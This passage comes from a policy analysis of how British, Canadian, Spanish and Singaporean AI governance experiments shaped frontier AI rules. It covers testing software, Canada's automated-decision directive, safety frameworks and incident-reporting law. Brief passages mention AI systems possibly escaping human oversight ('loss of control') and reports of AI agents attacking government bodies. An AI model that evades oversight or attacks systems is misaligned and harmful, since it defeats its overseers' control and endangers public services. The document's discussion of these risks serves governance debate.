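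The United States is the most important country that may have followed Britain's example. In May 2026 The Star reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that had some similarities to British practice. A classified American testing process followed in June. The similarities are weak evidence of British influence, because the United States had been testing models since 2024 and had its own security reasons to do more. If Britain's example did help persuade American officials, the result was awkward for Britain, which in September was second in line to test models, behind the United States.

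### Free testing software

British influence is easier to see in software. Anyone can use and modify Inspect, the institute's testing platform. To test whether a model can find errors in computer code, for example, an evaluator gives Inspect a set of faulty programs, chooses which tools the model may use and sets a rule for scoring its answers. Inspect runs the model on each program, scores the results and records every step. A colleague in another country can then run the same test on a different model and compare the results.

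The institute later added a collection of ready-made tests. In June 2026 it also published parts of the other software behind its evaluations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Beaumont adds companies and academics to the list of users, and calls the institute's tools the most widely used of any backed by a government. There are few other government-backed tools, although Singapore's Moonshot is one.

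Inspect is the institute's best case by the four tests of influence. An evaluator who runs it is using British code, so the influence is clearer than it would be from similar wording, which could be a coincidence. The influence should also last, because users already have the software and no foreign government can recall it.

But Inspect leaves the important choices to evaluators. They can run demanding or trivial tests, and the software sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope it will become the industry's standard tool, which suggests that it hasn't yet.

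### Joint tests and shared evidence

The international network has tried to make its members' results comparable. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, members tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute says the purpose was to improve test methods, so the exercise was not meant to decide whether a model was fit for release.

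The network has since turned to agreeing on good practice. Members published points of consensus in February 2026 and continued the work in Seoul that July. Both summaries have "open questions" in their titles. The work is slow but useful, and standards proposals such as Singapore's later draw on work of this kind. There is little sign so far that the summaries have led any developer to change a model.

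The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired it and the British institute coordinated the work. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations, which helped governments with very different views to support it.

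The Singapore Consensus used the International AI Safety Report as a foundation. A 2025 expert report that preceded California's law on frontier AI also built on it, drawing on its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. But this is influence over how people describe the problem, and Britain can claim only part of the credit because independent scientists from many countries wrote the Safety Report.

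The British government now wants to go further. On 30 November 2026 the institute published its directors' letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

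Speaking to a parliamentary committee the same day, Burnham quoted the letter and called for an agreement among the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. One of his four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The Prime Minister's Office says that the institute will publish proposals for international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. The institute has influenced its own prime minister, but other G20 members have not yet agreed to anything, and Burnham is still only asking companies to cooperate with the institute.

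### A British method at the Council of Europe

The Alan Turing Institute, a separate body that is Britain's national centre for data science and AI, has already had a method formally adopted abroad. It developed HUDERIA, a way to assess how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a version in November 2024.

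A public authority that wants to use AI to detect benefit fraud, for example, would first look at the setting and decide whether the system is risky enough to need a full assessment. It would then consult the people affected, including claimants. Next it would judge how severe, likely and reversible each harm is, and how many people it could affect. Last, it would plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and provide a remedy for people who suffer them.

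The case for British influence is strong. The Council's committee on AI asked the Turing Institute for a proposal while the committee was preparing a treaty. The institute published the proposal in 2022, and the final method keeps its name and much of its structure. The particular method was largely British, though the general idea came from elsewhere, as human rights assessments for companies had existed long before.

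Unlike Spain, the Turing Institute had an invitation from the people writing the rules when they needed a text. But HUDERIA has little to do with testing frontier models, since it assesses a system in the setting where someone intends to use it. It is also only guidance. Countries that join the Council of Europe's AI treaty must assess and reduce risks to human rights, but they can use another method.

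## How far did Canada's early rules for automated decisions spread?

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019, three years before the Turing Institute published its proposal. Like that proposal, the directive judges an AI system by its intended setting. An official answers a questionnaire, and the resulting score determines what the department must do before it can use the system.

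Canada released the questionnaire under an open licence, and an international catalogue lists it. There is much less evidence that other governments copied its questions or scoring. Within Canada, departments published few assessments in the early years, and the government failed to pass an AI law for companies.

### Decisions about people

The Directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect the legal rights, privileges or interests of a person or business, such as granting a benefit, admitting someone to Canada or approving a drug for sale. It applies even to systems that only score or summarise a file for the official who decides, and to systems that don't use AI. An old set of programmed rules is covered if it replaces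 human judgement, but a check that an applicant has reached a legal minimum age is not.

The Directive's coverage has some large gaps. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt because of its founding law. The armed forces are also exempt, although the Department of National Defence is not. National security systems are outside the Directive too, though the guide urges departments to follow as much of it as they safely can. The Directive also excludes experiments that affect no real clients, and systems from before April 2020 that haven't changed significantly.

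Canada could move early partly because it needed no new law. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration, issued the Directive under an existing statute as an instruction to departments. Because it is an instruction to departments, the Directive can't bind a bank or a software company.

### Duties at four levels

Each system receives an impact level, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). These are the main duties that vary by level in the version the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published in April 2023.

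| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and details of the system | Notice and details of the system |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
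| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with checks |
| Approval | None | None | Head of department | Treasury Board |

At every level, a department must test for bias, take legal advice, monitor the results and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

Officials have reviewed the Directive four times. The first two reviews mostly clarified it and added guidelines. The third, completed in 2023, extended it to decisions about federal employees, such as hiring. It also required departments to test the model, as well as the data, for bias and to publish at least a summary of the expert review before launch. Officials originally planned to review the Directive every six months, but this proved impractical, so they changed the interval to two years.

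The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that, before a system launches, a senior official confirm in writing that it meets the requirements. It also proposed extending the Directive to parliamentary watchdogs such as the Auditor General, defining unacceptable uses and dropping the duty to publish source code. The government updated the Directive in June 2025. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a company that sells digital services, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for older systems to comply.

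### Scoring a benefits system

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the May 2026 version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The points scored on these questions add up to the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consulting affected groups, checking data quality and keeping an audit trail.

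If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise, it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the level:

- Level I: 0% to 25%
- Level II: 26% to 50%
- Level III: 51% to 75%
- Level IV: 76% to 100%

Suppose a department builds software that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends to an officer whether to approve or refuse each one. The Directive applies because the recommendation helps the officer decide. The maximum scores below are official, and the other scores are invented.

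| Risk area | Maximum | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 92 |

A score of 92 is 54% of the maximum, which would put the system at Level III. But the department also earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%, so it deducts 15% from its score. That leaves 78.2 points, or 46% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II.

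Before launch, at least one qualified expert must review the system, and the department must publish the findings. The department must also analyse how the system affects people of different genders, ages and backgrounds, and post a plain-language notice wherever people apply. If it refuses someone, it must explain why and tell them how to challenge the decision. Staff must have documentation on how the software works.

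With one fewer mitigation point, the department would get no deduction and the system would stay at Level III. An officer would then have to make every final decision, and the head of the department would have to approve the system. Those are the two strongest protections an applicant could gain from the higher level, and a single point on a self-assessment can remove them. The deduction also makes Level IV hard to reach, because a department with good mitigation would need a raw score of about 150 out of 169.

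The instructions also tell officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, which can make a system look safer than it is. Expert reviewers are supposed to catch such errors. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to check the answers first and stop if they find a discrepancy. But a Level I system needs no expert review, so if a department underestimates a system's risks enough to rate it Level I, its answers may never be reviewed.

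Benefits systems can be rated Level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps prioritise benefit claims for recalculation record a raw score of 30, which put the tool at Level I, with no required expert review or public notice. That may well be the right level for a tool that mainly changes the order of officials' work, but outsiders have to trust the department's answers to the assessment.

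### Compliance at home

Departments had published only five assessments by the time of the third review, and the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a consultation report by the officials Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, offers several explanations for the low number. The Directive covered only systems that departments had developed or bought since April 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some institutions may not have known about the rules.

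By August 2024 the total had risen to 22, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), an article for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. Nearly half were for systems at the immigration department. Twenty-two is a small number for about 97 institutions over more than five years, but the rate of compliance is unknown because nobody has published a reliable count of the systems that needed an assessment.

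A newer federal register of AI systems might help to measure compliance with the assessment requirement. The government assembled the first version from published assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to questions in Parliament and other existing records. The register includes systems that seem to need no assessment, such as an assistant that answers public servants' questions about travel rules, so the number of registered systems without a published assessment isn't a measure of non-compliance.

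The assessments that departments did publish have been useful to people outside government. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that he was surprised to find a supporting analysis attached to the assessment of a tool that sorts work permit applications. The analysis helped lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin affected how the tool categorised people. They had requested such documents before, with little success. The information they gained through the publication rule is better evidence for the Directive than the number of assessments.

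Deshaies, who helps oversee the process, said the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. Many early ones came from IT departments, whose staff could describe the software but often knew less about its legal and social effects.

### Copies, similarities and mentions

Bitar and colleagues write that public bodies in other jurisdictions have drawn on the Directive as a best practice. They give no example with the claim, and they were describing their own team's policy, so the claim needs support from the other governments' documents.

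Canada's tool is easy to copy because the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* web page offers the software under the MIT License, which lets anyone reuse and change it. The page asks users to keep the licence notice and credit the source. A foreign questionnaire that included that notice, or Canada's unusual 80% rule and 15% deduction, would be strong evidence of influence.

Most of the available evidence is weaker. The OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, shows that people outside Canada noticed the assessment, but not that any government uses it. The entry also gives the question counts from an older version, 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation.

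Kaye compares the Canadian tool with one from the government of Dubai and another from a university in Ghana. In all three, organisations assess themselves and receive a score. But self-assessment questionnaires are common in business and government, and Kaye does not identify any shared questions or thresholds, or describe how one team learned from another.

The Button Newsletter finds the Directive's underlying principle, that greater potential harm requires greater scrutiny, in the EU AI Act and in American and international frameworks. That principle is too general to show that Canada influenced them. The methods also differ, since Canada adds up points for each system, while the EU mostly lists high-risk uses and products in the law.

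There is little evidence that Ottawa's early rules spread even to Canada's provinces, which should have been the easiest governments to persuade because they share a country and many legal traditions with Ottawa. *Canada Trends and Developments* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a Canadian law firm, describes a 2024 Ontario law that lets the province set rules for public bodies' use of AI. Ontario has left much of the detail to regulations it has yet to publish.

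Quebec went further, and its rules apply to private companies. Since September 2023, a company there has had to tell people when it makes a decision about them entirely by automated means. On request, it must explain the main factors and let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision. The Directive imposes similar duties to give notice and explain, but it also covers software that advises an official. The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, is a likelier model for Quebec's rules because it also singles out fully automated decisions. Alberta's newer rules for public bodies resemble Quebec's.

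Canada has also taken ideas from abroad. In 2024, five years after writing one of the first binding rules in the field, federal officials proposed replacing Canada's definition of AI with the OECD's. The existing definition referred to tasks that normally require "biological brainpower". The officials' examples of unacceptable uses included social scoring, emotion recognition and "untargeted" scraping of facial images to "create or expand" databases. The EU's AI Act, which had come into force that August, restricts the same practices and describes the last one in almost the same words. The timing and wording suggest that Canadian officials borrowed from it.

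The Directive therefore meets the first test of influence because it came early, but it does poorly on the other three. It has been a well-known example, and law firms still recommend it. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, calls the Directive and Canada's voluntary code "practical benchmarks" for organisations that use AI. But a company that uses the Directive as a benchmark can choose which parts to follow.

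### The failed law for companies

The government needed Parliament to pass a law before it could regulate private businesses. In 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have imposed duties on organisations that design or deploy "high-impact" AI systems. Like the Directive, AIDA would have matched duties to risk.

The government had put AIDA in Bill C-27 with two privacy laws. AIDA was the most controversial part, and the bill died before the 2025 federal election. Arnold and colleagues think this helps explain why ministers later chose to legislate on privacy separately.

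The Directive gave ministers little help with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. It rested on the government's control over its own departments, so officials had no experience of inspecting or fining companies. At about the time ministers introduced the Act, the Directive's third review found five published assessments, too few to show Parliament that the method worked. ChatGPT then shifted much of the debate to general-purpose models, whose developers can't know every decision their customers will use them for.

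In 2023, the same year as the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Canadian government introduced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced generative AI. It invited them to adopt common measures on safety and accountability until formal regulation took effect. The law that was supposed to replace the code never passed, and developers can still decline to sign it without breaking any AI law.

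### A small institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024, is the part of Canada's policy closest to frontier models. Canada has an advantage in its scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and in its research institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. Much of the Safety Institute's work has been funding such scientists.

The Canadian institute has modest resources. The national strategy of June 2026 includes C$50 million to expand its work on emerging risks, technical research and evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. The British institute receives more than that every year. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised that the Canadian institute would carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". If it publishes its findings, including problems that developers leave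 unfixed, it could provide transparency that Britain's institute has often lacked.

It would still need early access like Anthropic gave Britain's institute to Mythos. Research money alone is unlikely to secure that, because a developer gains little from sharing an unreleased model with an institute whose testers aren't yet as good as the developer's own.

### Law and strategy in late 2026

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. In it, the government promises jobs, training, wider use of AI and more Canadian control over technology. For safety, the strategy relies mainly on new privacy and online safety laws, along with the expanded institute.

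Two bills followed that month. Bill C-34, a digital safety bill, would impose a duty to act responsibly on companies that run AI chatbots. Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy rules for private business. It deliberately leaves out general AI regulation, but a company that uses an automated system to make or recommend an important decision about someone would have to explain the decision on request. If a bank used such a system to refuse someone a loan, that person could ask for an explanation much like the one the Directive already requires when a department refuses a benefit. This may be the nearest the Directive's ideas have come to binding companies across Canada, though the bill's origins in privacy law explain the requirement equally well. Parliament had not passed C-36 when Arnold and colleagues wrote their 2026 survey.

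In September, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said that Canada would have a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). Six days later he was discussing an international AI safety organisation with other G7 ministers, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026).

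This opens Canada to the criticism that it offers to lead other middle powers without a working AI law of its own. Canada will have to say what rules a safety body should support when it asks other governments to build one, and it can point to a directive for its own departments, a voluntary code and some unfinished bills. The strategy did little to address this criticism. Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*.

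The government's case begins with AI adoption. *Canada's AI for All Strategy* (Promislow, Burns and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the strategy treats trust as the basis for using AI with confidence, and privacy and online safety rules as ways to earn that trust. Ministers can add that AIDA spent years in Parliament without protecting anyone. Smaller laws aimed at familiar harms may have a better chance of passing, and they can cover AI without lawmakers having to agree on a definition of "high-impact".

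That argument is good for loan decisions and children's chatbots but less convincing for frontier models, because a right to an explanation does not stop a developer from releasing a model that can help with a cyberattack. Bill C-34 might reach some of these risks, depending on what acting responsibly turns out to mean. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, an advocacy group, called the bill a good first step but said its effectiveness depends heavily on such details (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*).

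## Have these experiments made frontier AI rules stricter?

Neither Canada nor Britain has a law that sets safety duties for developers of frontier models. The EU and California have such laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

The experiments in Spain, Singapore, Britain and Canada explain only a little of what frontier AI laws require. Their clearest effect is on safety frameworks, the published plans in which developers describe how they will identify and respond to severe risks. Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to promise such plans in 2024, and lawmakers elsewhere later required them. The experiments have a weaker link to rules on outside testing, and no apparent link to penalties or the power to stop a model. Britain may soon tighten its own law, although in spring 2026 its ministers were still answering calls for binding rules by pointing to voluntary ones.

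### Seven parts of stringency

Stringency means how much a rule demands. A rule can be strict in one respect and lax in another, so it helps to compare the parts separately:

- binding force: whether a developer breaks the law by ignoring the rule
- models covered: which models or developers the rule applies to
- safety framework: whether the developer must write and publish one
- outside testing: whether anyone other than the developer must examine the model
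- incident reporting: what the developer must report when something goes wrong, and how fast
- power to halt: whether an authority can stop a release or withdraw a model
- penalties: what a breach costs

A law might require a developer to publish a safety plan, let the developer choose the contents, and set a $1 million fine for ignoring the plan. This is stricter than a voluntary promise because a prosecutor can act on a breach. But it is still weak for a company with billions in revenue, which may find the fine cheaper than a month's delay.

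An experiment made a rule stricter only if the rule would probably have required less without the experiment. The drafting history therefore matters as much as the rule's text.

### The rules in late 2026

| Part | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Act binds, Code is voluntary | Law since January 2026 | Law from January 2027 | Voluntary agreements |
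| Models covered | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26; main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As California | Models that developers share |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; public summary where needed | Published, with redactions | As California | Promised at Seoul |
| Outside testing | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Developer discloses any it used | As California | By the AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees |
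| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | No duty specific to frontier AI |
| Power to halt | Commission can restrict or recall a model | None | None | None specific to frontier AI |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None specific to frontier AI |

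Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to spell out how providers of the most powerful models can meet the AI Act's general duties. Signing the Code is optional. A company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did, must still meet the duties and show compliance some other way.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly transparency laws. They require developers to tell the public and the state what they are doing about catastrophic risk, but mostly let developers decide what to do.

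The federal government has no column because it has mainly contributed by testing models, through its own institute and the classified process that began in June 2026, rather than by publishing standing duties. It has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, but it may deter legislators in other states. Singapore and Canada have no columns because their measures for developers of advanced models are voluntary and, unlike Britain's arrangements, involve little regular testing before release.

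### Safety frameworks and the Seoul summit

Britain and South Korea hosted the second AI summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 they announced the companies' promises, and other organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's press release lists an unusually mixed group of 16 original companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, and China's Zhipu.ai.

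Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company measures the risks of its frontier models and when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". If safeguards couldn't keep the risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". For example, a developer might rule out a model that gives a novice substantial help with making a dangerous virus. Its framework would describe the test for that ability and the safeguards it would add, and the company would hold the model back if those safeguards failed. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to encourage outsiders to report flaws, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports.

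Companies set the threshold themselves, which is the weak point. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a risk is intolerable if the company judges it to be. Governments could give their views "as appropriate", but no inspector would check the result.

The Seoul deadline still seems to have led some companies to publish frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so in early February 2025, within about a week of the Paris summit, and that timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Mistral and several others missed it and faced no penalty.

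Later rules contain much of what the companies promised, but they divide it up in an odd way.

| Promise at Seoul | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Send it to the AI Office; publish a summary where needed | Publish it |
| Define intolerable risk | Define acceptable risk | Define thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Hold back a model if safeguards fail | Proceed only if risks are acceptable | No direct duty |
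| Explain how outsiders are involved | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Describe any use of outside evaluators |
| Protect model weights | Meet a security goal | Describe security measures |

The American laws adopted the promise to publish, while the European Code adopted the promise to stop. SB 53 still gives the promise to stop some indirect force, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework says the company will withhold a model that fails a certain test, releasing that model could break the law. But the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

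The Seoul summit came early enough to have influenced all of these texts. It took place about fourteen months before the Code and sixteen months before California's governor signed SB 53. But it was too late to affect the AI Act's underlying duty to evaluate and reduce systemic risk, which negotiators had settled in December 2023.

The Seoul promise could also plausibly have influenced Europe's Code. Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, also chaired the working group on reducing systemic risk that helped write the Code. When the companies made their promise at Seoul, he said that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor. One of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped create Britain's institute while advising the British government. The AI Act also requires the AI Office to consider "international approaches"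 when it helps draw up codes. We can't trace any particular sentence in the Code to Seoul from this evidence, but the drafters can hardly have overlooked the Seoul text.

There is less evidence from the United States. SB 53's opening findings describe safety frameworks as a good practice that major developers had already adopted voluntarily. They add that some developers still report too little, which is the argument for making the practice compulsory. The findings come close to acknowledging the summit's influence, but they credit the companies and don't mention the summit.

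The companies had started earlier. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind's framework appeared on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The hosts acknowledged this in their press release, which calls for frameworks from companies "where they have not done so already". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, issued at the end of the summit, makes the same exception.

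California also had a draft bill before anything was signed in Seoul. In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write a "safety and security protocol". The governor vetoed it, and Wiener returned the next year with SB 53. New York's legislators used the phrase "safety and security protocol" in the version of the RAISE Act that they passed in 2025, before later amendments brought it close to SB 53. By the test of shared content, New York was borrowing from California.

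Britain can fairly reply that it encouraged one of the early company policies, OpenAI's framework. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued a paper on what good ones might contain. OpenAI's framework came afterwards, but Anthropic's policy was older than the paper.

The experiments made the rules on published frameworks modestly stricter. At the Seoul summit, firms on three continents promised to publish frameworks, as a few American companies already did. That made it easier for lawmakers to require them, since a company can't easily call a duty unworkable after signing up to it. But a state with its own draft and several company policies to copy would probably have reached something similar without the summit, and Britain shares the credit for Seoul with South Korea.

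### Spain and the binding duties in the AI Act

Spain was more directly involved than Britain in the most consequential decision about making AI rules binding. It held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023, so its officials negotiated the AI Act with the European Parliament on behalf of the member states. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led the talks.

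The Commission's 2021 proposal set no duties for general-purpose models. In June 2023 the Parliament asked for duties on every foundation model. That autumn the Spanish negotiators circulated a two-tier plan, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, and in a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They worried about holding back European developers, and France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules.

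Their objection put the whole law at risk. In the Council, at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a decision of this kind. The three had about 47% between them, so they needed only one more government to block it.

After three days of talks, the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It kept the two tiers and set the threshold for the upper one at 10^25 training operations, roughly the number used to train GPT-4. Companies could use codes of practice to show that they complied, which partly met the three governments' demands, but the duties themselves would be legally binding.

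The result was stricter than the French, German and Italian proposal, but it exempted smaller models from much of what the Parliament had asked for. Spain deserves some credit for both features. Artigas pushed for an agreement, and a presidency decides when to do that and which compromises to put to the other governments.

Spain's sandbox does little to explain that influence, since no company had entered it yet. Preparing the pilot may have helped Spanish officials understand the draft Act better, but any country holding the presidency would have needed to know the draft well. It also helped that the Parliament insisted on binding rules and that everyone wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. If the talks had failed, Belgium would have inherited them in January.

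The early experiments in Spain, Singapore, Britain and Canada did not make duties for frontier models binding, nor did they determine which models those duties cover. The obvious precedent for a threshold based on training operations was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU's lower threshold covers more models, but none of the four countries' pilots or guidance had tested a threshold of this kind.

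### Outside testing and the ten gaps

Britain hasn't written outside testing into its own law, even though the AI Security Institute's work makes testing the area where one would most expect British influence. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) is largely about the consequences. The MPs call the institute's work "invaluable" but warn that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access before release, or any action if the institute and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

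The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules:

1. no definition of acceptable harm or risk
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
3. no independent check on developers' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and use inside the company
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory incident reporting
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
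8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. weak protection for whistleblowers

Other jurisdictions have at least partly filled several of these gaps. The European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, and California protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The first country where a government body routinely tested frontier models now has fewer legal powers over them than jurisdictions that started later.

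The eighth gap mostly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a developer has released the weights, a recall has almost no effect. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way, and that these models are cheap enough to become common in Britain.

The committee believes no single remedy would be enough. It proposes targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It is also collecting evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure that convention in 2027. The convention is essential because, as the MPs concede, most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. A legal right of access would work best against a developer that wants British customers.

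The committee can't make law, but the prime minister has moved in its direction. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the exchange in which Burnham set out his principles for AI. Burnham suggested that the independent experts who check on developers might be embedded in the companies' laboratories. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told him that the principles echoed its report, and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. This illustrates the third gap, since an evaluator who depends on the company's consent may not be free to publish everything.

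Abroad, British testing has probably had a small effect on the EU Code and very little on the American laws. The Code expects signatories to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for evaluators and can't find any. Britain's free software and trained staff make the second exception harder to claim. One of the Code's vice-chairs also helped found the British institute, so some direct influence is plausible. But several developers had used outside testers before the institute existed, so the idea wasn't new. California allows developers to use no outside evaluator as long as they disclose this.

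### Incident reporting and the Cyber Bill

Incident reporting is the part of British law most likely to change soon. The change would come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers wrote mainly to protect essential services from hackers.

Under the bill, a regulated organisation would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would also have to report some incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service. Data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems would have to warn affected customers too.

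On 12 October 2026 the government said it would look at extending this regime to AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes a plan to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from "loss of control", when autonomous systems escape human oversight. Officials would also consider how organisations should report near misses, in which an AI system almost causes serious harm. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, explained to Parliament the same day that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

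A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that its official purpose is to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation (rules made under an act) after consulting industry.

Critics think the clause reaches much further than that. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and punish those that refuse. These powers would apply to companies that count as "critical suppliers" under the bill. If an electricity company used an AI model to help run its network, the model's developer could count as one even if it had no office in Britain. Smith adds that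 the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had little time to examine it.

The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. The government describes its plans, while Smith describes what the wording would let a less cautious government do. Both matter, because the secondary legislation will determine whether a developer has to file a short incident report or open its systems to inspectors. Smith's complaint about the timetable is strong, because a power over foreign developers is a large addition to a bill about hospitals and data centres, and Parliament usually examines secondary legislation less closely than a bill.

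Smith is less convincing when she blames regulatory friction for delayed and withheld models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so other causes, such as privacy law or commercial choices, must explain the delays there. The EU figure is four percentage points higher, which suggests that stricter rules may add to the delays but do not drive developers away.

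The bill isn't law yet. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from early testing. The institute gave ministers expert staff and evidence about autonomous agents, and it is helping to plan the response to incidents. The main rival explanation is the incidents. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada in the weeks before the announcement. A government without an institute would have felt that pressure too, though it might have taken longer to decide what to ask developers to report.

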